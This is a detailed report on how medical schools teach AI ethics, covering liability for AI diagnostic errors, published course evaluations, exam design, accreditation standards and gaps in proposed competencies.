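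Two other AMA publications are more about the profession than about lawsuits. The AMA's report *AI and the Practice of Medicine* examines physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society also produced a list of "five enduring responsibilities", which presents trust, judgement and ethical conduct as the foundation of care, according to Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026). A student could accept all five responsibilities and still think the hospital should pay when its software fails.

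State medical boards have placed more responsibility on the doctor. After their national federation published principles on AI, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected that these would make the physician solely liable, Law360 reports. Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 scheme, told Law360 he was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. Part of this dispute may come from confusing the kinds of responsibility. Boards discipline doctors but don't award damages, so they can reasonably expect a doctor to justify every decision without implying that the doctor should pay for every error.

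Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the tools perform, arguing that flaws in black-box models are hard to spot. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and not to impose monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. It can keep a device off the market but doesn't compensate patients.

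All of these organisations want someone else to bear more of the cost. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but students should notice that none of the organisations speaks for patients. A useful class exercise would be to assign each of these positions to a group of students, and the patient's position to another group.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to claim against manufacturers. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes in a device or over the internet. EU countries must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

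Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. They have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. Several rules help with the problem of opacity:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has presented a plausible claim.
- If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
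- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the patient has shown that they are likely.

The maker can challenge any of these presumptions. It can remain liable for defects that arise after sale from updates it controls or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the maker is outside the EU, the patient can claim against the importer or the maker's representative in the EU.

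An error by an AI tool still isn't automatically a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect perfect diagnosis. The directive also leaves malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. European patients may therefore find it easier to claim against a tool's maker, but no easier to claim against a doctor who misused a sound tool.

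### A missed brain bleed

In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old American woman arrives at an emergency department at 2 a.m., 20 hours after a sudden, severe headache. A medical student takes her history and learns that the pain peaked within seconds. The doctor orders a brain scan, and software reports no bleeding. No radiologist works there at night, so hospital policy lets doctors act on the software's result until one reads the scan in the morning. The doctor sends the woman home. At 8 a.m. a radiologist finds a small bleed, but before the hospital can reach her she bleeds again and suffers permanent brain damage.

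The maker sold the software for moving suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and its instructions warn against using it to rule out a bleed. The hospital never tested the software on its own scanners.

| | Moral blame | Professional accountability | Legal liability in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Considerable, though the policy invited the mistake | Must explain the decision to the patient's family, the hospital and perhaps the licensing board | Likely |
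| Hospital | Considerable, for a policy that ignored the instructions | Must investigate, tell the family and change the policy | Likely, for its own policy and for the doctor if it employs them |
| Maker | Little, if it gave a clear warning | No medical licence to lose, but must deal with complaints and regulators | Unlikely on these facts |
| Student | None, if they passed on what they learned | Answers to the supervisor and the medical school | Unlikely |

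The doctor's mistake was to order no further test after seeing the software's result. Small bleeds become harder to see on a scan over time, so standard care after 20 hours would include another test, such as examining the fluid around the spine. Under Price, Gerke and Cohen's scheme, this case counts as nonstandard care with an injury to the patient. Judging by Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the software's agreement is unlikely to help the doctor much.

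The hospital may be more to blame than the doctor. It used a tool for sorting scans as a substitute for a radiologist, and this policy would have endangered patients on other nights too. Under the AMA's proposals, the hospital would also be accountable for the harm if it had required the doctor to use the software. But the policy only allowed doctors to act on the software's result, and it left this doctor free to order a further test.

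The maker would deserve much more blame if its own tests had shown that the software missed a third of small bleeds and it had left this out of the instructions, or if its sales staff had encouraged the hospital to use the software overnight in this way. The patient would also have a stronger claim, but she would still have to find the evidence. In the US, that means getting a court to order disclosure during a lawsuit. In the EU, she could also benefit from the new presumptions if the maker refused to comply with a disclosure order.

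If the software had flagged the bleed and the doctor had dismissed the alert, the case against the doctor would be stronger and would barely involve the software's maker. That would be true even if the software had raised many false alarms that week, although evidence of them might make a jury more sympathetic to the doctor.

The student has no licence and can't decide whether to send a patient home, so the supervising doctor and the hospital are accountable for the woman's care. A patient can still sue a negligent student. Medical schools usually insure students for supervised work, but the insurance may not cover what a student does without permission. Courts differ on whether to compare students with other students or with qualified doctors. A student who lets a patient mistake them for a doctor is in a weaker legal position.

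What the student did with the history matters most here. The sudden onset was the best clue that the woman needed another test, and the student knew it. If they told the doctor, they did their job. If they kept quiet because the software had found nothing wrong, they share some of the blame, though less than a qualified doctor would. If they had used a chatbot to summarise the history, and the summary left out how fast the pain began, the doctor would have had no reason to suspect anything was missing. The student would then deserve much of the blame, particularly if they hadn't checked the summary or told the doctor where it came from.

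## How has AI ethics been taught, and did students learn it?

Several medical schools have published accounts of how they teach AI ethics, usually in a session of one to three hours with a case for students to discuss. Students like these sessions and report understanding the subject better afterwards. There is much less evidence that students know more or reason better, and none of the schools studied how its students later treated patients on the wards.

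### Four American sessions

*Implementation of a Novel Case-Based Session for Medical Students* (Fernandes, Lisker and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-hour discussion at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York. All 170 second-year students took part in autumn 2024 as part of a required bioethics course. They had about an hour of preparation, including a short reading on a proposed code of conduct for AI in health care, and could also attend a 45-minute lecture. For the discussion, they split into 13 groups, each with one or two teachers.

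In the case, an insurance company uses a large language model to help decide which prescriptions to pay for. A patient with depression and anxiety needs a drug, but the system rejects the prescription because the patient hasn't tried cheaper drugs. Students discussed how to protect such a system against bias, how it could balance cost against a patient's needs, and how open the company should be about using it. They then applied each of the four principles to AI in health care. At the end, small groups wrote down what they had learned, and the teachers used ChatGPT to condense the 55 responses into three paragraphs for the class.

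This case is well suited to teaching the conflict between one patient's needs and the burden on everyone else. It is less useful as practice with clinical AI, because the doctor in the case doesn't use the software and never has to decide whether to trust it.

In San Antonio, Cunningham and colleagues had students use AI during the class. All 236 first-year students attended a lecture of about an hour on how language models work, how to write prompts, and how AI use relates to the four principles. They then spent up to two hours in groups of 12 to 16, asking a language model about breast cancer screening. Teachers handed out short summaries of the screening guidelines so that students didn't have to spend the session learning about breast cancer. The exercises covered transparency, bias, consent and privacy, and students finished by discussing how to preserve their own skills.

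Jones and Anstey, in *Foundations in AI Ethics for Medical Students*, describe a 90-minute session that 144 students attended at Oregon Health & Science University in 2024. A student led each group, with a doctor from the faculty present. In the published plan, students first spend about 30 minutes with a chatbot. They ask it for a personal statement for medical school and a talk on a medical topic, then compare the talk with a standard reference work and look for invented citations. The class itself has four parts:

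- 15 minutes on what the chatbot did well and badly;
- 25 minutes on two patient cases;
- 25 minutes on when students and doctors should use AI, and how a supervisor should judge work done with it;
- 25 minutes on what AI may do to society and to access to care.

In one case, a radiologist finds nothing significant on a smoker's lung scan, but software flags a small area. The radiologist looks again and confirms an early cancer, which surgeons remove. In the other, a woman with dark skin has a mole that has changed in size and colour. A tool trained mostly on lighter skin classifies it as benign, so her dermatologist decides to wait, and six months later she has late-stage melanoma.

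The pairing is helpful because students see AI both prevent and cause harm. However, each case gives the outcome, so students know whether the software was right before they discuss it. A teacher could stop the melanoma case when the tool classifies the mole as benign and ask what the dermatologist should do next. A good answer would be that a changing mole is a warning sign whatever the software's result.

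The published plan is also a revision that the school hadn't yet taught when Jones and Anstey described it. Students who took the original version had asked for more expert input and more time to discuss the chatbot exercise. Some had privacy concerns about opening a ChatGPT account and entering personal details, and one group objected to requiring students who oppose AI to use it. The revised version partly addresses these complaints by letting students enter fictitious details.

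At SUNY Upstate in New York, Schulman, Razavi and colleagues recruited three students with a background in machine learning or engineering to write teaching cases about software for X-rays, tumour samples and photographs of the retina (*A Case-Based Framework for Teaching Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Education*, 2026). Each case starts with a patient, explains the technology, raises a problem such as liability or who owns the data, and returns to the patient. A class of 140 fourth-year students then worked through all three cases in a one-hour online session.

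### A full day in Japan and an elective in Germany

*Evaluation of a Problem-Based Learning Program's Effect on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Ota, Asada and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day program of about seven hours at Jichi Medical University in Japan. The 118 students in the study were in their fourth year, about to start full-time clinical work. They watched a video in which a man with shoulder pain uses an AI app. The app's first diagnosis is muscle pain and its second is a heart attack. The man is convinced he has muscle pain, but his worried son asks a medical student whether the app is reliable.

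After a 35-minute lecture on AI, groups of seven or eight students identified the problems in the case, and the students researched them individually. The groups then had 70 minutes to write an explanation for the father and son. Five tutors supervised 16 groups using a standard guide, and an instructor reviewed the case at the end.

In *Pilot of a blended learning model on medical students’ communication skills*, Töpfer, Fritsch and colleagues (2026) evaluated an elective at the University of Rostock in Germany that combined three online modules with four classes. It mostly covered general communication, but students also tried a symptom-checking app and other digital tools in practice consultations with actors. Six students who took the course and seven who didn't then sat an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners use a checklist to mark how a student handles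 a simulated task.

### What did the schools measure?

| What the school measured | Courses, out of these six | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students' opinions of the course | 6 | Mostly favourable |
| Self-rated understanding or familiarity, before and after | 4 | Higher afterwards in all four |
| Knowledge, with a test | 2 | A small gain in Japan; San Antonio tested students only afterwards |
| Written reasoning about a case | 1 | More students in Japan mentioned bias and privacy |
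| Behaviour with an actor | 1 | Better advice about an AI tool in Rostock, among 13 students |
| Behaviour with real patients | 0 | |
| Patients' health | 0 | |

**Opinions.** Students at Albert Einstein rated the session 4.51 out of 5 for relevance and 4.36 for whether the school should keep it. Only 94 of the 170 replied, and those who found the hour dull may have been less likely to. *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students* uses interviews to evaluate the AI module of *Medicine in the Digital Age*, an elective in Mainz. Interviews can give a fuller picture of what students think, but they can't measure how much a class has learned.

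**Familiarity.** Schulman and colleagues asked students which of 12 technical terms they knew in the context of AI. After the session, the share who said they knew a term rose by an average of 24 percentage points for the five terms it covered and 6 points for the seven it didn't. This comparison is a useful check, because general enthusiasm would have raised both groups. But a student can recognise "neural network" without being able to explain it. Only 81 students answered after the session, down from 101 before it, so the less interested may have dropped out.

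**Knowledge.** In San Antonio, 97 students took a voluntary five-question quiz after the session and averaged 3.77. They were not tested beforehand, so the scores don't show how much they learned from it. The weaker students had the most difficulty with a question about transparency and using AI outputs in care decisions, which is closer to ethics than prompt writing is.

The Japanese students took the same 24-question test three times. Their median score was 17 at the start, 18 after the 35-minute lecture and 19 at the end of the day. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. The test was also a poor measure of ethics. Most of its questions covered how AI works, and the median student already had full marks on protecting personal information before the course began.

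Ota and colleagues also asked students, before and after the course, to write how they would explain to a patient the danger of believing an AI diagnosis. The number who mentioned bias rose from 10 to 25 out of 118. When students were asked separately what doctors should be careful of, the number who mentioned personal information rose from 36 to 50.

Ota and colleagues interpret this as a move from abstract to concrete thinking, but some of their figures are evidence against this. In the explanations for the patient, 27 students mentioned symptoms at the start and 15 at the end, and the number who mentioned an examination fell from 18 to 7. For a man who may be having a heart attack, these matter more than how developers trained the app. But the number who mentioned a hospital rose from 9 to 17. The researchers counted words. To find out whether the explanations had improved, someone would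 have to grade them without knowing which came first.

They also compared which words students used next to each other before and after the course. In the explanations for the patient, 264 word pairs appeared both times, 1,030 only before and 989 only after. The overlap was therefore 264 of 2,283 pairs, or about 12%. They regard this as a sign of a major change in how students thought. But people who answer the same question twice will use many different words anyway. Without a comparison group that wrote twice with no teaching in between, we can't tell whether 12% is unusually low.

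**Behaviour.** The Rostock examiners gave up to two points for advising the actor about an AI tool. Students who had taken the elective averaged 1.8 and the others 0.6. This is the most encouraging sign from the six courses that teaching changes what students do, but it comes from only 13 people. Töpfer and colleagues write that they assigned students at random, yet the six who took the elective had signed up for it, so they may have been keener to begin with. They had also practised with such tools, while the others may not have expected them in a consultation about diarrhoea.

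None of the six courses tested students again months later. A larger comparison need not take much extra work. A school could teach half of a class in March and the other half in April, and test everyone in between, so all the students would still get the teaching.

### Why feeling more confident may not be a gain

The Albert Einstein and San Antonio surveys were both retrospective. After the session, students rated their current understanding and what they thought it had been beforehand. This can help when students overestimate their understanding before a class. Suppose a student would have rated her understanding of bias 4 out of 5 before the class because she did not know how much there was to learn. Afterwards, she realises that it was really a 2 and is now a 3. Ordinary before-and-after ratings would show a fall from 4 to 3, although she has learned something.

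A student who learned nothing might give the same survey answers as one who did learn. People expect a class to have taught them something, and they can produce an apparent improvement by rating their past selves too low.

Greater confidence can be harmful if it makes a student check AI advice less carefully. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice misled even the doctors who had received AI training.

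In Japan, students rated their confidence at 3.78 out of 5, lower than their ratings for the course's relevance, how well it held their attention and their satisfaction with it. Ota and colleagues suggest that the lower rating may reflect healthy humility. Students may also have been less confident because they wrote an explanation for the patient but never practised giving it. A more informative survey would ask students how sure they are of each answer in a test, then check whether, for example, the answers they are 90% sure of are right about 90% of the time.

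### How could a school examine these skills?

Teachers often sort exams using a pyramid that the medical educator George Miller proposed in 1990. From the bottom up, its levels are "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". *Preparing the AI-Ready Dentist* recommends testing AI skills at the top two levels. In one OSCE station suggested for "shows how", a dental student interprets software's estimate of tooth decay risk and explains it to a simulated patient. For "does", supervisors would watch how clinicians use AI in real practice.

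*A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends written or computer tests for knowledge, OSCE stations for skills, and situational judgement tests for attitudes. In a situational judgement test, students read about a dilemma and choose or rank possible responses.

Attitudes are the hardest of these to mark fairly. Gong and colleagues' list includes the attitude that physicians bear ultimate responsibility for AI-assisted decisions. As the disputes over liability show, a well-informed student might think the hospital or the software's maker should bear some of it. A test with only one right answer rewards agreement instead of judgement, so it would be fairer to mark how well students defend a view. The paper's ranking of priorities is also unreliable, because its abstract and its results list different top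 fives.

An OSCE station can test several of these skills at once. In this invented example, the student has two minutes to read and eight minutes with an actor who plays a 78-year-old man with diabetes. Software has analysed a photograph of his retina, flagged possible damage from diabetes and suggested a routine appointment with an eye doctor. The student reads on a card that no doctor has looked at the photograph yet, and that 100 of every 1,000 patients at clinics like this one have such damage. The software flags 90 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 without damage. The maker gives no separate figures for people over 75.

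The actor begins by saying that he must be going blind because the machine is 90% accurate. Later he asks if it works for people his age. He mentions that a shadow appeared at the edge of his vision yesterday only if the student asks about his eyesight. The shadow could be a detached retina, which needs attention the same day.

| Marking point | Two points | No points |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the software's part | Says that software flagged the photograph and no doctor has looked at it yet | Implies that a doctor made the diagnosis |
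| Asks about his eyesight | Finds out about the shadow | Talks only about the software |
| Explains the risk | Says that about half of the people it flags have the damage | Says that he is 90% certain to have it |
| Is honest about the evidence | Says that the maker gives no figures for his age group | Assures him that it works for everyone |
| Changes the plan | Tells him he must see an eye doctor today, and alerts the supervisor | Keeps to the routine appointment |
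| Checks his understanding | Asks him to explain the plan in his own words | Asks only whether he has understood |

Examiners can give one point for a partial answer. A student who keeps to the routine appointment should fail the station whatever their total score, because the patient could lose his sight. The shadow is included to identify students who become so absorbed in explaining the AI that they forget the patient, as some of the Japanese students may have done.

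One station isn't enough to judge a student. The school should also include a station where the software is right and the student's first impression is likely to be wrong, or students will learn that the safe answer is always to overrule the software. Two examiners should independently mark some of the same performances to see if they agree, which the Rostock team didn't do.

### What do accreditors require?

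American medical schools may soon have to teach the use of AI under new standards from the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits MD programmes. The LCME's *Standard 7 Proposed Changes Table* (2025) would add the "appropriate use" of AI and other new technologies to the required content on patient care. The LCME considered edits to this draft and approved a final version in early 2026. The new standards take effect on 1 July 2027. Their exact wording is in the LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), which supersedes the proposal.

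The proposed wording doesn't mention ethics, so a school could argue that a practical class on AI tools is enough. But it is hard to teach "appropriate" use without discussing when use would be inappropriate.

The same revision removes requirements closely related to algorithmic bias. HealthDay's *Medical schools no longer required to teach health inequities* (2026) reports that schools will no longer have to teach about health care disparities, amid political pressure over diversity programmes. According to The Center Square's *National medical school accreditor drops remaining DEI requirements*, the LCME also no longer requires schools to teach students about bias in themselves, in others and in the delivery of care. Schools can still teach these topics, but if they cut them, students will find it harder to understand why a program that predicted costs accurately could still disadvantage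 Black patients.

Ota and colleagues report that Japan's education ministry revised the national model curriculum in 2022 and made the use of information science and technology a core competency for all future doctors.

These requirements apply to schools, and neither by itself adds questions about AI to licensing exams. That may limit their effect, because students tend to study what they expect to be tested on.

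### Are teachers prepared?

Quinn and Coghlan proposed that ethics teachers should learn some AI and teach it themselves, but nobody had tested the idea at the time. The Albert Einstein session partly tested it. Its 22 teachers were doctors, lawyers, nurses and others who had led bioethics discussions before, and most had no special training in AI. They had a written guide and 45 minutes of preparation that day. Fernandes and colleagues conclude from the students' favourable ratings that other schools could do the same.

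The ratings are good evidence that experienced ethics teachers can lead an enjoyable discussion about AI after brief training. They can't show whether what the teachers told students about bias or privacy was correct. The format also takes a lot of staff time. Twenty-two people each spent 45 minutes in training and an hour teaching, which adds up to about 39 hours for a one-hour class.

Other schools had more visible problems. In San Antonio, the preparation was optional, and some students asked for more discussion, which led Cunningham and colleagues to suspect that some teachers had lectured instead. In Oregon, where the doctors in the room might know little about AI, one group complained that the guide barely explained what AI is, and another was glad to have someone there who knew the subject.

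*CGEA Artificial Intelligence Framework for Educators* (Pylman, Lowry and colleagues, 2025) sets out AI competencies for medical teachers at every skill level, and these have already shaped a national webinar series. Schools can use the framework to plan training, but it doesn't measure how many teachers are ready. None of the reports on the six courses describes testing the teachers, though a school could easily start by giving them the students' quiz.

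## Where do the proposals disagree, and what do they leave out?

The proposals name mostly the same ethical topics, but they disagree about how technical the teaching should be, where and when it belongs, and whether bias is mainly a fault in data or in society. They also leave topics out. The longest list of objectives, for example, does not require students to learn how to report an AI error, or what to do when the company that sells a tool has influenced the hospital's choice.

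### Must students be able to build a model?

McCoy and colleagues compare AI to MRI and think doctors can judge a tool without knowing how to make one. *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, a 2026 review, agrees that the aim isn't to turn doctors into data scientists or software engineers. *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students* supports a more technical education, arguing that doctors should help develop and scientifically test new AI tools as well as assess finished ones. The systematic review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* found both views in its sources. Some recommended teaching students core computer science, while others argued that doctors needn't fully understand a black box if someone can validate its results.

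The scoping review with 170 objectives has since appeared in final form as *What the AI era doctor should know* (Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues, 2026). Of its 54 sources, 46 propose teaching some theory, but only seven contributed to the competency on developing and training models, and six to the one on preparing data. Hunt and colleagues define the theory domain as not requiring deep computer science, although one of its objectives is to build a neural network.

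Ethics seems to require much less than that. To understand why the cost program disadvantaged Black patients, a student has to know what a label is and that training reduces the error in predicting it. Some hands-on work could still help, and it requires no programming. A teacher could supply a finished model, let students switch the label from cost to chronic illness, and ask them who enters the top 3%. Building a model from scratch is better suited to an elective for students who hope to join a development team.

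### A separate course or part of existing ones?

Quinn and Coghlan wanted to put AI ethics into existing ethics classes, and most later authors also prefer to spread AI across the curriculum. McGrath and colleagues argue that students forget isolated workshops and that such workshops separate the technology from daily clinical work. They cite the precedent of evidence-based medicine, which was once a novel addition and is now part of ordinary clinical reasoning. *Integrating AI Literacy into Medical Education* describes how teachers matched AI content to existing organ-system blocks after a survey of 529 medical, nursing and pharmacy students.

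Other teachers have chosen a separate course. Ten Spanish universities have one, and McGrath and colleagues cite an AI literacy course that Levingston and colleagues created for first-year students. The main advantage is that somebody is clearly responsible for the subject and can examine students on it. When a school spreads the same content over 20 classes, a lecturer who is short of time can skip the AI case and nobody may notice. In Nabatanzi and Waiswa's *Medical Schools asked to integrate AI into training* (2026), Ayub Twaha, a regulator at Uganda's medical and dental council, says that schools sometimes submit a "fancy curriculum" and don't implement it. He wasn't arguing for separate courses, but they would be easier for his inspectors to check.

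The evidence can't settle this dispute. In the scoping review's supplement, *What Should the AI Era Doctor Know?*, seven of the eight sources that evaluated a pilot's outcomes concern electives, and the eighth doesn't specify. Of the 54 sources, 27 recommend required teaching, but none of those evaluated a pilot's outcomes. McGrath and colleagues are also testing their framework through a four-week elective, which is a reasonable way to start but can't show whether teaching spread across required courses works.

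### Before or after students start seeing patients?

Hunt and colleagues classify seven of their sources as preclinical, seven as clinical and 14 as both. The other 26 don't specify. The Canadian Delphi study by Singla and colleagues is in the preclinical group, and Weidener and Fischer's seven principles are in the clinical group.

McGrath and colleagues want to begin in the first year because students need time to practise, which is also why schools teach physical examination early. The argument for waiting is that a first-year student knows too little medicine to tell whether a chatbot's diagnosis is plausible.

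Simoni and colleagues use both periods, assigning 12 of their 37 objectives to the first year and 19 to the clinical or final years. The researchers, rather than their Delphi panel, added these years afterwards, so the timetable has less support than the objectives do.

They place the rules on data protection and consent in clinical care in the clinical or final years, which is risky because a student can paste a patient's record into a chatbot on the first day of a placement. A first-year objective mentions data privacy, but it concerns the use of AI in medical education. Students should learn the privacy rule before they can open a patient's record. They can learn to judge when to trust a diagnosis later, as their medical knowledge grows.

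### Is bias a measurement error or a social problem?

McGrath and colleagues treat bias mainly as something to check when appraising a tool, alongside its clinical validity. Russell and colleagues want health professionals to explain how social, economic and political systems influence AI. Sharifah Sekalala, a professor of global health law at the University of Warwick, is more openly political. Nabatanzi and Waiswa report that at a workshop in Kampala in August 2026, she asked who controls AI, who benefits from it, whose data it uses and who bears the risks. The AAMC's *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* recommends including experts in sociology and ethics when planning an AI curriculum, which would make room for such questions.

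The scoping review splits bias into two themes, placing "Bias and Equity" (10 sources) under ethics and "Biases of AI Systems" (eight sources) under theory. The ethics objectives include the digital divide, while the theory objectives concern the settings and data preparation that developers use. If an ethicist teaches one theme and a data scientist teaches the other, students may never connect them.

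The cost program shows why they should. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by measuring it, but the measurements alone couldn't explain why Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. A student who knows that some people struggle to get care has a reason to distrust cost as a label before anyone has measured the bias.

A tool can also be accurate for every group and still be used unfairly. Suppose a clinic's model correctly predicts which patients are likely to miss appointments, often because they have no car or can't leave work. The clinic then books two such patients into each slot, so when both arrive, one has to wait. A more accurate model wouldn't make this fair, but the clinic could use the same predictions to offer these patients transport instead.

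The measurement approach is easy to test students on. It is also less exposed to politics, which matters now that the LCME has dropped its requirement to teach health care disparities. But doctors who are taught only measurement will be able to find a gap between groups and have little idea what caused it.

### What is missing from the longest list?

The table compares six possible gaps with the nearest of the 170 objectives.

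| Possible gap | What the list includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who bring a chatbot's advice | Explaining AI to patients and correcting misconceptions | Responding to advice the patient has already received |
| AI that acts with little supervision | Deciding which work must stay under human judgement | Overseeing software that acts before a doctor looks |
| Reporting AI incidents | Recognising and responding to adverse effects | Telling anyone who could fix the tool |
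| Commercial interests | Costs, revenue and the medical AI market | Conflicts of interest in choosing a tool |
| Refusing a tool, or having to use a better one | Overriding an output, and choosing suitable tools | Refusing a tool the hospital requires, or a duty to use one |
| Schools in low-income countries | Fair access and the digital divide | Using AI where nobody is available to check it |

It is surprising that this list omits patients' own chatbots, because Katznelson and Gerke raised the issue in 2021 and Hunt and colleagues mention it in their discussion. Other proposals cover it. Simoni and colleagues expect students to respond with shared decision-making and good evidence when patients bring information they found using AI. McGrath and colleagues add that a patient might start a voice assistant during the appointment to interpret the doctor's recommendation.

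A student could practise this with an actor playing a patient who refuses a blood pressure drug because they read in a chatbot's answer that it damages the kidneys. The student should ask what the patient typed and exactly what the answer was. It may have been a correct warning for people with a particular kidney condition, which the patient may or may not have. It would be a mistake to dismiss or accept the advice just because it came from a chatbot.

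AI that acts with little supervision already exists. Hunt and colleagues cite a 2018 trial of an autonomous system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease in primary care. The IACAI framework, on the website of MedBiquitous, the AAMC's technology standards programme, suggests that learners explore artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people across most tasks. Those topics are worth discussing, but students also need to know how to supervise narrower systems that already make decisions.

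For example, software might renew 300 repeat prescriptions overnight and get three wrong. A doctor who checks 30 of them at random the next morning has only a 27% chance of seeing any of the errors. Random checks may be enough for a skin cream. For a blood thinner, a doctor should probably approve each renewal first, because the patient could bleed before anyone finds the mistake. Students could decide which drugs belong in each group and who should be able to switch the system off.

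McGrath and colleagues include error reporting, but only in residency. That seems too late, as a student can see an AI error on the first day of a clerkship. Reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would notice. If 40 doctors like the one in the skin cancer example learned of and reported every cancer the tool missed in patients with darker skin, the hospital would expect about 80 reports a year, compared with only 20 if the tool worked as well for these patients as for those with lighter skin. A useful report would include the tool's version, its input and output, and what happened to the patient.

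Commercial interests affect the teaching as well as the tools. The AAMC recommends that schools consider partnerships with leading AI organisations and industry for up-to-date content and practical tools. It doesn't discuss what a school should do when its partner sells the product that students are learning to judge. Eleven of the scoping review's 54 sources came with disclosures, ranging from an editorial role to founding or owning shares in a company. A disclosure doesn't make a proposal wrong, but students should learn to ask, as they would with a new drug, who paid for a study, who chose the tool and whether the hospital earns more by using it.

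The list also omits the question of whether a doctor may refuse to use a tool at all. A doctor who thinks a sepsis alert is unreliable can override each warning, but may not be allowed to turn the alert off. The answer should depend more on the patient's interests than on the doctor's preferences. A doctor has a good reason to refuse a tool that nobody has tested on similar patients, but a general dislike of AI is not a good reason, just as a dislike of laboratory machines would not be. The duty to use a tool is strongest when trials show that it helps similar patients, the hospital has it and the patient doesn't object. A doctor who refuses under those conditions should at least tell the patient and offer a referral.

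In poorer countries, the usual advice to have a human check the AI may be impossible to follow. Twaha told the Kampala workshop that AI could give health workers a second opinion where specialists are scarce, and Ambrose Ruyooka of Uganda's technology ministry said there that a human must verify its results. But a nurse who uses AI because no radiologist is available can't ask one to confirm the answer. Students in such places need to learn which findings they can check themselves, when to send a patient to a distant hospital, and whether an imperfect tool is better than no specialist opinion.

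*Medical students' and faculty members' perceptions and experiences of AI integration*, a review of interview studies, found that some participants in Nepal, Palestine, Nigeria and Morocco doubted that the subject was relevant. Uganda's regulator disagrees, and plans to look at AI teaching when it next inspects the country's medical schools. Simoni and colleagues suggest that schools with little money start with the basics, using free chatbots and open teaching materials. This could leave students practising on tools that nobody has tested in their language or on their patients.

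### A proposal built around one tool

*From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) starts from a single task, editing the notes that software drafts from a recorded visit. It argues that this software has turned doctors from writers into editors, and that medical schools don't teach the editing. Trainees have a strong reason to adopt these tools. The paper cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which users saved an average of 13 minutes on records per eight hours of scheduled time, while residents saved 94 minutes.

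The framework has four skills:

| Skill | Stage | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Introduced before clerkships | Correct a draft that contains planted mistakes and omissions |
| Checking the reasoning | Clerkships and residency | Correct a draft whose facts are right but whose emphasis is wrong |
| Writing without AI | Clerkships through residency | Write a full note with the software turned off |
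| Adjusting trust | After clerkships or early in residency | Decide whether to use, edit or reject each draft |

The second skill is the least obvious. Suppose a man talks about his sore knee for ten minutes and chest pain for ten seconds. A draft that puts the knee first and the chest pain in the last line contains no false statement, but the next doctor could easily miss the chest pain. Raka and colleagues would wait until clerkships to teach this skill, since students must know which details are clinically important. In the exercises on trust, trainees also rate their confidence in their review and compare that rating with the errors they caught.

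*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* provides some evidence about what these drafts get wrong. In the 200 visits it analysed, clinicians mostly corrected facts, especially orders for tests and procedures (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%). They edited language style much less often (7.2%). The figures leave out errors that clinicians missed, which is why planted errors are useful in teaching.

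The scoping review's list is much vaguer about this task. Students must evaluate the accuracy of AI outputs and reject unsafe ones, but no objective requires them to check whether a note emphasizes the right things, keep writing notes without AI, or measure how many errors they miss. Simoni and colleagues include AI for documentation, but they only ask students to describe it, and not until the final year.

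The general lists cover patients' rights better than the framework from Raka and colleagues, which mentions consent only as a reason a trainee might have to write a note unaided and omits privacy and liability. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* lists consent, liability and retention as unsettled questions about these tools, along with "upcoding", or billing for more than the visit justified. A student trained only on the framework might learn to write excellent notes without learning to get the patient's consent before recording a visit.

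*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* would also teach trainees to recognise biased language, and would let them use the software only after they had shown they could write good notes themselves. Raka and colleagues also want writing to come first, although this fits awkwardly with having students edit AI drafts before clerkships. They acknowledge that nobody has established how well a student must write before starting to use AI.

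Teaching built around one tool may date quickly. *Marathon Without a Finish Line* (2025), a commentary by an MD/PhD student, warns against fixating on any one tool or technology. Raka and colleagues reply that the skills in their framework will remain relevant for as long as AI drafts notes and people review them, whichever product a hospital buys. This is a good answer because the framework is built around a task, though it would need changing if hospitals began to file notes that no doctor had read. The framework is also untested, and they don't suggest how many planted errors a student must find to pass.

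That last omission is common. *AI Competency*, a 2026 article, describes four steps in developing competencies: listing them, designing the training, choosing assessments and setting pass levels. It finds that much of the discussion about AI has not gone beyond the first step.

### Can a full curriculum take any more?

*Transforming undergraduate dental education* argues that a school should add AI to a full curriculum only if there is substantial evidence that students benefit and agreement that AI matters more than what it would displace. There is little such evidence for AI ethics so far.

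The most common reply is that schools can teach AI in existing classes. McGrath and colleagues point to the medical school at the University of California, Davis, which built health systems science into other courses without adding credit hours. Hunt and colleagues also expect teaching AI throughout the degree to be more feasible than a separate course. This needs no new slot in the timetable, but it still takes time. A school that adds a 15-minute AI discussion to 20 existing classes uses five hours, and 20 teachers each have to cut something. Less existing teaching is lost only when the AI case replaces an older one that taught the same principle.

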